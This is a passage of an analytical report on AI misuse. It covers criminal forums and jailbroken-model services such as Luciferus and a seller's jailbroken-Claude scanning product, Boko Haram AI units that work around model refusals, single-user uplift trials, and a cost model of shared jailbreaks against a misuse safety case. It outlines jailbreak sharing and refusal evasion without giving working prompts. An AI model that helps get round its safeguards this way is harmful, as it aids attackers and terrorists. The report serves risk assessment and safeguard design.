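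Both studies could also have missed successful use. Hughes and colleagues looked only at forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues included more exclusive ones, but they note that members may withhold their most valuable knowledge and that some contributors are probably undercover security analysts. Both datasets end in 2025, and coding models have improved a great deal since then, so the complaints about bad code are probably the most outdated part of the findings.

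### Selling to people who have no know-how

A forum reader has to find a jailbreak, test it and replace it when it stops working. A seller can do this once for many customers. The seller jailbreaks a mainstream model or takes an open-weight model without safeguards, then charges for access through a website or chat account.

Criminal AI products have a poor reputation. Dupont and colleagues counted 27 of them in 50 conversations, and 21 came up only once or twice. Members dismissed several of the best known as scams and worried that others might be police traps or secretly send the buyer's stolen data to the seller. Buyers have little way of checking what they are paying for. The researchers suggest that police could exploit this distrust by flooding the market with fake products.

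The technology behind the products is often ordinary. Hughes and colleagues quote one group of sellers who said, when they left the market, that their much-publicised product was only an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues also summarise an earlier study by Lin and colleagues, which found that the 212 services it examined ran on only eight underlying systems. More recently, The Record reported that newer versions of WormGPT, the most famous criminal chatbot, were adaptations of existing models. Buyers who lack know-how may still find these products useful, just as people pay for software they could in principle have assembled from free parts.

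In 2023, a forum member was selling fake nude pictures of women for a dollar each, with discounts for larger orders. Hughes and colleagues see this market as a sign that safeguards prevented most people from making such pictures themselves. They suggest that researchers could track the prices over time as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work.

Two cases from 2026 show how little outsiders usually know about these products. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that researchers at the security company Sophos saw advertised on 24 August. According to the seller, it answers requests without moral restrictions and runs on the seller's own 120-billion-parameter model. The researchers could not verify the model's size or any of the claims about performance and privacy. They believe, with low confidence, that the service runs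 on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The price was also unclear, because the advertisement listed subscriptions from $35 to $75 a month and the service's website listed them from $22 to about $47.

The researchers tested one request. They asked the cheapest version for a simple remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker control someone else's computer, and received an explanation and source code. This supports the claim that the service answers direct requests for malware, but it doesn't show that the malware works, because the researchers did not run the code. They concluded that services like this give less skilled people abilities that used to require an experienced developer. That may well be true, but one untested program is weak evidence, especially when beginners can get ready-made trojans elsewhere.

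The other case concerns a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report from the security company Cato Networks, describes how Trim went from teaching to selling. In March 2026 Trim had just joined the forum and wanted to earn its members' trust. Trim posted a free guide that described six ways of jailbreaking Claude Opus and recommended other models for cases where Claude still refused. Another member replied in technical detail and confirmed the methods. On 21 June Trim returned with a product that scans a website for weaknesses and writes a report on them.

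Cato's researchers established what Trim posted and roughly when. Maor dates the guide to 13 March, but *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report on the same research, dates it to 31 March. The product therefore followed the guide by 82 to 100 days. Most of the other details come from Trim, who claims that one of the methods works 90% of the time, that a scan takes less than ten minutes, and that the product uses instructions adapted from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, the hidden text with which a developer guides a model's behaviour. Maor reports no test of the product and no sales. Maor calls it commercially deployed, but Trim was still offering free access to the first 50 testers and looking for partners to make money from it.

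Trim plausibly got a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to work, given that 0DIN knew of 91 jailbreaks for that model. The uplift from the model is unclear, because the product also includes 14 conventional scanning tools, most of which would find weaknesses without any AI. Measuring what the jailbroken model adds would require comparing the full product with the same 14 tools alone.

The products also differ in how a developer could stop them. Trim's product depends on access to Claude, so Anthropic could block the jailbreak or the accounts. If Luciferus runs on an open-weight model, neither measure would affect it, but its customers still depend on the seller to keep it online. Trellix, another security company, describes a criminal AI tool that buyers install on their own machines. No provider can see what the buyers do with it or ban them, and it keeps working if the seller disappears.

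### Trainers and AI units in Boko Haram

An armed group can choose whom to train and order others to consult them, whereas forum members and sellers mostly deal with strangers. The main evidence that one has done so is *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, which published it on 10 July 2026. According to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, Juelich found that Boko Haram's factions used AI at every stage of their military activity, from preparing missions to reviewing them.

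The study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes Juelich as saying that people were willing to talk because of almost a decade of work on the subject and a lot of trust-building. For that reason, few other researchers could have done these interviews or could repeat them.

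HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* cites former members of Islamic State West Africa Province, which is aligned with Islamic State and is one of Boko Haram's two rival factions. They said that foreign operatives came to the faction's camps several times between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders how to use AI. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers handed out laptops, explained how to prompt and jailbreak chatbots, and helped with accounts and later problems. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, adds that the laptops came with software for encryption and for hiding the user's location.

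Groups other than Boko Haram may also have received such lessons. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023. Former members of the rival faction also described receiving AI training through different jihadist contacts. Juelich suggests that knowledge of AI spreads through the same channels as knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics.

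Both factions then set up AI units behind the front line. According to HSToday, the units trained commanders, queried the models and turned the answers into advice for the leadership. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent back an answer.

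An armed group saves training time when a small unit uses the model on behalf of all its fighters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it takes 20 hours to teach someone to use a model well. Training 500 fighters would take 10,000 hours, while training a unit of ten to answer questions for all of them would take 200. The unit also gets more practice than any single fighter could, because it sees everyone's questions and the model's refusals. But a message passed through several people may lose important details, and a fighter who does not understand the answer cannot simply ask the model to explain.

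Interviewees said that models sometimes refused requests about weapons or attack planning, and that trained members got around some of these refusals. When they couldn't, they asked the outside trainers for help. They also switched accounts if a platform blocked one or if using it became risky. A fighter with no laptop and no prompting skill could thus benefit from techniques that people in another country had worked out. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that the group's use of AI "is institutionalized through specialized units and internal training".

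Former members believed that all this had made them more dangerous, and some credited AI with more powerful explosives. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), one former fighter says, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another told Juelich that the group had once sent 200 fighters on an operation and lost 60, and that it had learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough.

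The interviews cannot show how much of this was due to AI. Losing 60 fighters is itself a strong reason to try smaller units. The group had also long received outside advice on weapons and tactics, and if knowledge of AI came by the same routes, the two kinds of help would be hard to separate even with good records. Juelich does not measure the gain or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Measuring uplift would require a comparison with the same fighters, commanders and trainers working without a model, and there is no such baseline.

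Another weakness is that the interviewees were recalling past events, and may have exaggerated what their group could do or played down their own part in it. The general picture is more believable because former members of the two rival factions, which learned from different contacts, described similar units. The evidence is weaker for details such as the size of one training session.

Reports disagree about when the interviews took place. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner dates them to 2025 and 2026. At least some must have taken place in 2025 or later, because interviewees described training sessions held in 2025. Either way, much of the testimony concerns models and safeguards that developers have since replaced, and Juelich did not test whether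 the group's methods would still work.

In October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five AI models had failed a safety test by Tech Against Terrorism. This makes it less likely that the problem has gone away, but the result does not show whether the answers would have helped a group like Boko Haram, or what its trained members could get from the models that passed.

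Experts also differ on how much the Boko Haram case means for terrorism in general. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, December 2026) presents Boko Haram as just the start. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment likely to be among its most important uses. The two views are closer than they sound, because better weapons maintenance and fewer planning mistakes are cumulative improvements that could still lead to many deaths. Some interviewees said they were open to using weapons of mass destruction, but they described only conventional uses of AI.

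### How forums, purchases and coaching compare

A person who wants to misuse a model can learn from a forum, buy a service or get coaching within a group. These routes differ in what the person has to learn and in how well the arrangement keeps working after someone leaves.

| | Forum | Purchase | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Readers who make the effort | The seller; the buyer learns very little | Selected commanders and members of the AI unit |
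| How fast | Minutes to copy a jailbreak, far longer to learn to judge answers | The buyer can start at once, after the seller has spent weeks or months on the product | Unknown; trainers returned several times over about two years |
| If one person leaves | Posted techniques remain, but there may be nobody to repair them | A hosted service may close; a copy on the buyer's machine keeps working | The unit can continue, but the group may lose a trainer's help with refusals |

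Forums reach the most people but require the most effort from each of them. A reader can copy a jailbreak in minutes, but it may stop working within days, and the reader then has to return for another. Losing an ordinary member hardly affects a forum, but losing a very active one could, since a few accounts supplied a disproportionate share of the jailbreaks in the 2023 data on public communities.

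Buying a service is the quickest option for the customer, but it also leaves them most dependent on one other person. According to a forum member quoted by Dupont and colleagues, the original WormGPT disappeared from the forum where it began after a journalist exposed its author. Its customers could not replace it themselves, because they had never needed to learn how it worked. Other sellers soon offered products under the same name.

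Coaching requires the most organisation of the three routes, including trainers, equipment and money, but it is the only one that regularly puts an experienced person between the model and the user. Someone in an AI unit can reject a bad answer, rephrase a question or ask a colleague, skills that forum beginners lacked. HSToday notes that the people, devices, payments and access rules make the capability more durable than the knowledge of any single member. But because access is restricted, if a faction lost its whole unit, most of its fighters would know no more about prompting than before.

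These studies don't establish that coaching works better than forums, because they covered different kinds of users. The forum studies covered a broad population of members and found that most were doing little with AI. Juelich interviewed people from an organisation that had already adopted it, and nobody has counted the armed groups that tried AI and gave up. Researchers know least about purchases. They have seen advertisements for Luciferus and Trim's product but have no evidence of what customers did with either.

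The routes are also connected. Trim used the reputation gained from a free guide to launch a product. An AI unit could copy techniques from the same guide or pay for the same product, and its members would probably make better use of either than a lone beginner would. If police arrested Trim, the scanning service would probably close, but everyone who had saved the guide would still have it.

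## What trials of single users measure and leave out

Uplift trials usually leave out most of the help that forums, sellers and trainers provide. Three trials from 2026, two on biology and one on computer attacks, had more than 50 participants each. Their results ranged from no detectable gain to more than a threefold gain, and their participants differed in prompting know-how.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

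In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with the laboratory steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. From June to August 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, working with harmless materials. A randomly chosen half could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the others could use only the internet.

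Participants received a goal for each of five tasks but no protocol, so they had to work out the method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

| Task | Success with internet only | Success with models too | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
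| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Cells, DNA and virus all completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The last row was the main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance. Only nine people completed all three tasks, five without models and four with them, so the result is weak evidence either way. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

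The participants with models did better on four of the five tasks, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models raises the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold, with a 95% chance that the true figure is between 0.74 and 2.62. They put the chance of any gain at about 86%. Participants with models also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

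The upper limit of 2.62 makes a very large gain unlikely, but only for novices who use mid-2025 models the way these participants did. Their use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens each. Heavier users were not clearly better at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Each standard deviation of extra use went with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so a substantial link is still possible. Token count is also a poor measure of skill, since someone who keeps getting bad answers may keep asking.

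Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that score well on biology tests helped so little. One is that the models are less useful to a novice at a laboratory bench than their test scores suggest. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. That makes sense for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and better prompting would do little to change it.

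The other explanation is that the participants didn't know how to use the models well. All of them had taken a four-hour course in using language models, but the researchers suggest that effective use may take more expertise. They say the trial may underestimate what more proficient novices could achieve, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

### Biology questions on a screen

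Novices gained much more from models when the work was entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people tasks from eight biology benchmarks, which are standard test sets. The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, and the researchers randomly chose which participants could use models. The longest task had a 13-hour limit.

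Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the gain in accuracy. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy in the trial rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%.

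*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the 4.16 with the laboratory result and suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the laboratory estimate is a ratio of success rates, so the fairer comparison is between about 3.5 and 1.4. The trials also differed in the kinds of participants and tasks.

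The gains from models varied by task. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 5% without models and 28% with them. Experts without models scored 22%, but they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. On a long virology design task, models brought no gain. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, so they had already done much of the searching that a model might have helped with.

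The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%, a synergy ratio of about 0.5 in the terms of Vaccaro and colleagues. The researchers gave the models only the questions, without worked examples. A novice who picked the best model and copied its answers would therefore have scored about twice as high.

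Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the models' strongest contributions. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. A few participants had found questions from that test online, so this result may not mean much.

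In the trial, 89.6% of participants with models did not mention struggling with refusals in the notes they wrote after each task. The researchers had a language model check the notes for such mentions, and did not ask participants directly whether they had difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some of the 89.6% may have met a refusal, switched to another model and not written about it.

The analysis of the notes was also noisy, since it found signs of model refusals for 22% of the participants who were not supposed to have access to models. On the long virology task, however, two of the four models that the researchers ran without human users refused most or all of the prompts. Participants could choose among many models, so a refusal by one may not have delayed them for long.

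### Attacks on practice computers

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three chains of tasks, each a complete attack on a practice system. Some participants were novices and others had technical skills. About half could use AI models.

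Most of the differences in chain completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains with or without AI, so those chains provide little information about who would gain most.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came from some combination of basic skills and the motivation to carry on.

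In RAND's trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all the people with AI, needed at least three follow-up messages. This is consistent with the 89.6% in the biology trial because RAND counted everyone who met a refusal, while Zhang and colleagues counted only people whose notes mentioned a struggle. The refusals slowed participants in RAND's trial, and someone with a tested jailbreak might have avoided much of the delay.

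The results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process got stuck.

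Sperisen and colleagues tested no new human participants, so their study was not another uplift trial. But novices in the first trial almost never completed the harder challenges, so anyone who can install the agent now has a very large advantage over those novices. For tasks like these, prompting skill may already matter much less than it did with the chatbots of 2025.

### Why trials keep participants apart

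The table compares the three designs. All the models date from 2025.

| | Laboratory trial | On-screen biology trial | Cyber trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio | RAND |
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices, in cohorts of 10 and 47 | 157 novices and technical users |
| Time | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Eight hours |
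| Main models | Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, o3; GPT-5 from week five or later | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | o3, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safeguards | Classifiers off | On | On |
| Training in AI use | Four hours for both groups | None described; some participants had experience | Not mentioned in RAND's summary |
| Contact | Forums read-only; chat, messaging and email blocked; the two groups in separate spaces | No rule described | Not mentioned in RAND's summary |

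The statistical reason for blocking contact is to prevent spillover, in which one participant's treatment affects another's result. Suppose 10% of people succeed without a model and 30% with one, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If a quarter of the control group got enough help from people with models to do as well as they do, the control group's success rate would rise to 15%, and the measured uplift would be only 15 points.

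Spillover also makes uplift harder to define. If participants don't affect each other, each person has just two possible results, Y(1) with the model and Y(0) without it, and the uplift is the average of Y(1) − Y(0). If they do affect each other, a person's result also depends on who else has the model. With 153 participants, there are 2^153 ways to assign access, and each could produce a different result for the same person.

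Sharing within the group with model access causes another problem. If one participant finds a good prompt and nine others copy it, their ten successes come from a single discovery. Treating them as ten independent results makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* includes preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It warns that participants who know each other or work in the same place may share information, which can give the control group AI help indirectly. Control participants can also use commercial models at home. Four of the 76 control participants in the Active Site trial admitted to occasional use, although excluding them did not change the conclusions. Participants can also affect each other's results physically, for example by contaminating shared equipment.

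AI agents can affect each other's results too. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on progress that another model had already made on a target system, which saved time and money.

In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues blocked messages mainly to simulate a novice who learns laboratory skills without outside help. With a messaging app, a participant in either group could have asked a biologist about the task. As a side effect, blocking messages also stopped participants with models from asking anyone how to prompt the models.

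The ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, shows how hard it is to exclude all help. The researchers had a lone attacker in mind, so they isolated participants to stop them copying each other. The task was to make bacteria produce the precursor of insulin. Within two attempts, four of the five people with ChatGPT and three of the five without it finished the procedure. Laboratory analysis confirmed the product for three people with ChatGPT and two without it.

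But when participants got stuck, an expert helped them, sometimes by suggesting how to write the next prompt. The people with ChatGPT thus received a little coaching in using it, though none from each other. The researchers also helped the control group, which may have narrowed the difference between the groups. They acknowledge that uplift within groups matters too, and that how much a study should isolate its participants depends on the kind of attacker it is about.

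Some researchers have tested teams. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 experiment with 15 teams, in which teams with a language model and the web did not do significantly better than teams with the web alone. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of people learning about language models, one group of novices could study together and had to record whom they worked with and how often.

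### What the participants knew about prompting

Participants in the Active Site trial could read Reddit, so they still had access to much of what other people had written about using models, including old advice on prompting. But the rules kept them from getting coaching, such as by describing a failed attempt and asking other people what had gone wrong.

Participants had little use for jailbreaks because the classifiers were off. Refusal training is part of the model and may have remained, but the tasks were harmless. Turning the classifiers off gave participants better access than jailbreaks from most forums could, so a community that shared only jailbreaks could have added very little to their results. In the other two trials the safeguards were on, and how well participants coped with refusals depended on the skills they already had.

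The four-hour course at Active Site taught some of the skills needed to get accurate and usable answers. It covered prompting, the use of images and documents, and ways to reduce invented answers, but used no examples from the trial's tasks. All participants took it before the researchers assigned them to a group. STREAM's interviewees recommend a similar approach, because a course for the model group alone could also teach that group some biology and inflate the apparent uplift.

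Even after the course, 40% of the people with models apparently never uploaded an image, although a photograph could show a model what their cells looked like. The true share may be lower because the count left out uploads to Claude. A more experienced user could have told them about image uploads in a minute. That might not have helped much, since people who uploaded more images were no more successful at growing cells.

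The researchers at Active Site partly settled which model to use by picking three developers whose models did well on biology tests, but participants still had to choose among those developers' models. Zhang and colleagues offered a wider choice, and about half of their participants expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers. Having to choose a model must explain some of the gap between the novices and the best model alone, because the novices had to guess which model was best, while the researchers could identify it afterwards. A community that compares models could have narrowed the gap by recommending one.

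In all the trials, the hardest thing to give participants was the ability to judge answers. At Active Site, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than the control group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. In the on-screen trial, 83% of participants with models tried to check the answers, but they were still far too confident. When they reported complete confidence, their average score was only about 45%.

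These results also show why a community's advice might not carry over from one task to another. Advice to trust the model more would probably have raised scores in the on-screen trial, but in the laboratory it might have led people to order the wrong DNA. Mistakes were easier to notice in RAND's capture-the-flag challenges, because a participant knows an attack has worked when they find a hidden piece of text.

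### Samples and newer trials

How much know-how participants bring to a trial depends on whom the researchers recruit. STREAM's interviewees advise collecting data on participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI. The standard itself recommends that researchers define "novice" and explain how they found their sample. It warns that employees of an AI company may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that colleagues can easily help each other in trials meant to measure individual performance.

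Both warnings apply to the on-screen trial. Its novices were new to biology, but some had experience in prompt engineering or in testing language models, and the participants included expert red teamers, people who test systems by attacking them. Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff working in person. If they swapped tips between tasks, the result already reflects some shared know-how, but nobody can tell how much.

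The ten participants who alternated between conditions could also carry knowledge from one task to the next. Someone who had learned some biology from a model might do better on a later task without one, which would make the measured uplift too small.

Active Site's participants were closer to ordinary beginners in AI use, but half of them were studying or had studied a biological subject. The researchers also recorded each participant's experience with language models. Among participants who had access to models, those with more experience were not clearly more successful at growing cells. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends deciding before a trial how to compare people with different levels of AI literacy, and recruiting enough participants to do so. Even with 153 participants, Active Site had too few successes to make this comparison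 for most of its tasks.

Developers' own trials have often been smaller. Gupta and colleagues list a 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic that had eight participants and found no evidence of uplift. In a later Anthropic trial, which Zhang and colleagues describe as one of sustained work by novices on acquiring bioweapons, the uplift ratio was 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. The difference suggests that the choice of model matters, although small samples make such ratios unreliable.

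A trial from November 2026 used newer models but was also small. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 people who wrote plans for reconstructing a virus that could serve as a weapon. Ten used the company's Beam model before its release, and ten used Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial had no comparison group that used only the internet. The plans were hypothetical, and nobody tested them in a laboratory.

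The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was a large outlier. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, but this does not follow, because the trial had no internet-only baseline. Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

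## What sharing does to the cost of getting past safeguards

An expert may need many hours to find a jailbreak that somebody else can reuse in minutes. In a single-user trial with the safeguards on, participants who are refused have to find a way around the refusal alone or do without the answer. In a community, only one member has to find a technique, and the others can use it until the developer blocks it.

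### Spreading the cost of one discovery

Suppose someone spends D hours finding a technique, and every user, including the finder, spends c hours applying it. If n people use the technique before the developer patches it, they spend D + nc hours in total, or an average of D/n + c hours each.

With D = 40, c = 0.5 and n = 100, the average is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 hours. A person working alone would spend 40.5 hours, 45 times as much.

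| Users before the patch | Average cost per user |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5 hours |
| 10 | 4.5 hours |
| 100 | 0.9 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.54 hours |

The average time per user can't fall below the time it takes to copy the technique. Once many people share a technique, making it harder to find raises the average only slightly. If D, the time needed to find it, doubles from 40 to 80 hours, 100 users spend an average of only 1.3 hours each. Patching sooner raises the average more. If ten people a day take up the technique, 100 people use it before a patch after ten days, but only ten use it before a patch after one day. With D at 40 hours, those ten spend an average of 4.5 hours each.

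The average also doesn't show how unevenly the time is split. The finder spends 40.5 hours and the other 99 users spend half an hour each, so a later user deciding whether to try has to consider only the half-hour.

All this assumes that the finder shares the technique for free and that others can recognise that it works. Sellers of jailbroken access charge for it, and some groups keep techniques secret so that developers won't patch them, which keeps n small. Readers of a public forum also have to find out which techniques still work. If only one in ten does and a reader can't tell which without testing, the reader has to test ten on average, so copying a working technique takes five hours instead of half an hour.

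Heavy use can itself lead the developer to patch a technique. If the developer has a 2% chance of noticing the technique each time someone new uses it, it will reach about 50 users on average, even if many more people want it. With 50 users, the average time per user is 1.3 hours.

### The chance that somebody succeeds

A large community is also more likely to find a technique in the first place. If N people search independently and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For 200 people who each have a 1% chance, this is about 87%.

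If none of the 200 users share the techniques they find, an average of about two will get past the safeguards. If everyone who finds a technique shares it with the whole group, there is an 87% chance that all 200 will get past them, and the average rises to about 173. If only one in four of the people who find a technique is willing to share it, the chance that the group gets one is 39%.

People who read the same forum tend to try the same ideas, so their searches are rarely independent. If the 200 people form 20 groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries the same thing, they make only 20 separate searches and the chance of a discovery drops to 18%. The safeguards may also have no flaw that any of these people could find. If the chance of that is 50%, and each person otherwise succeeds with probability 2%, each person's overall chance is still 1%, but the chance that somebody succeeds is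 only 49%.

A community that shares its failures can search more efficiently than people working independently. Suppose there are 100 equally promising approaches and only one works. If 100 people each pick one at random, there is a 63% chance that somebody picks the right one. If they divide the list so that each person tries a different approach, somebody is certain to find it.

### A safety case based on individual effort

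A developer judging whether safeguards are strong enough has to compare the effort needed to get past them with the effort attackers are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this might work for a hypothetical AI assistant. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In this example, the danger comes from novices, defined as people acting alone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An "attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

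The developer starts with two time-cost curves, which give a novice's chance of success after t days of work. S₀(t) is for novices with no AI assistant, and S₁(t) is for novices who have the assistant without its safeguards. Experts on the threat estimate both curves, using tests of the model's capabilities for S₁.

The developer then needs the distribution of effort, f(t), which describes how long novices will keep going before they stop. Combining it with a time-cost curve gives the expected harm per year:

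R = a × h × ∫ S(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and h is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success, taking into account that some people give up early and others persist.

The calculation accounts for safeguards with the safeguard evasion cost curve. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer harmful requests that experts chose as representative. For each member, the developer records how many requests the assistant has answered after a given time spent evading safeguards. Red-team members keep their accounts throughout, but the developer adds the time they would have lost to a ban. A separate team estimates this time by trying to get around identity checks. The developer combines the members' curves and extrapolates them to estimate E(r), the total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests.

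Suppose novices without safeguards in their way make Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they need E(r) longer to reach the same point. The new time-cost curve, S₂, therefore satisfies:

S₂(r/Q + E(r)) = S₁(r/Q)

As an invented example, suppose a novice makes three requests a day and has a 10% chance of success after 30 days, or 90 requests. If evading the safeguards 90 times takes another 60 days, the novice doesn't reach that 10% chance until day 90. If 40% of novices would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90, one-eighth as many reach it. The assistant's uplift is the expected harm calculated with S₂ minus the expected harm calculated with S₀.

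The safeguards also change during the attack. Every 24 hours, the hypothetical developer retrains the assistant and classifiers on jailbreaks that its classifiers detect, people report online or a bounty programme brings in. During testing, the developer also patches the safeguards whenever a red-team member has had three requests answered. The experts in the example judge that a real novice could not use more than three answers a day, but without these extra patches a red-team member who found a universal jailbreak could get through the whole set of requests before the daily update.

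### When novices can copy

Clymer and colleagues consider sharing mostly outside their equations. The uplift model treats each attempt as independent and does not make a technique easier for the second novice than for the first. However, they recognise that people with no harmful aims may find and share jailbreaks after release, so they have the red team continue its work during deployment. The team may then use published jailbreaks and buy others on black markets, with the same resources as a novice. If the estimated risk is heading above the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

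A shared technique lowers the measured effort needed to evade safeguards once the red team has found it. The paper's definition of a universal jailbreak even requires it to be easy to copy, since applying it must be automatic or trivial for a person.

Suppose other users post a universal jailbreak that the novice who needed 90 days can copy in half an hour, and post a replacement after every daily patch. Thirty copies take 15 hours, about two working days, so the novice reaches the 10% point after about 32 days. Daily patching would still help if replacements were slow to appear. If a new technique came out every third day and lasted one day, the novice could use the assistant on only one day in three and would again need about 90 days. The delay would come from waiting for new techniques, and it would be shorter for anyone who could use several days' worth of answers at once.

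Copying also makes the fastest red-team result more important than the average. Suppose five testers need 20, 60, 90, 120 and 160 hours to find a universal jailbreak, an average of 90. In a community, the fastest would post it after 20 hours, and the others would each need half an hour to use it. Clymer and colleagues want red-team members to be more competent, on average, than novices. That makes sense if novices have to find techniques alone, but novices who can copy benefit from the work of the model's most skilled user, who may be better at finding jailbreaks than anyone on the red team.

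The independence assumption matters less for average harm than for how the harm is spread over time, because expected harm adds up the same way whether or not attempts are linked. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and once in 20 years a leaked jailbreak gives each of that year's attempts a 20% chance of success. If no attempts succeed in other years, the long-run average is one success every five years, the same as if every attempt had a 1% chance. But we would expect all four successes in the year of the leak, which could be much harder for a society to cope with.

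Clymer and colleagues simulated a worst case in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to carry out their projects, so a one-month response was fast enough. That response would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

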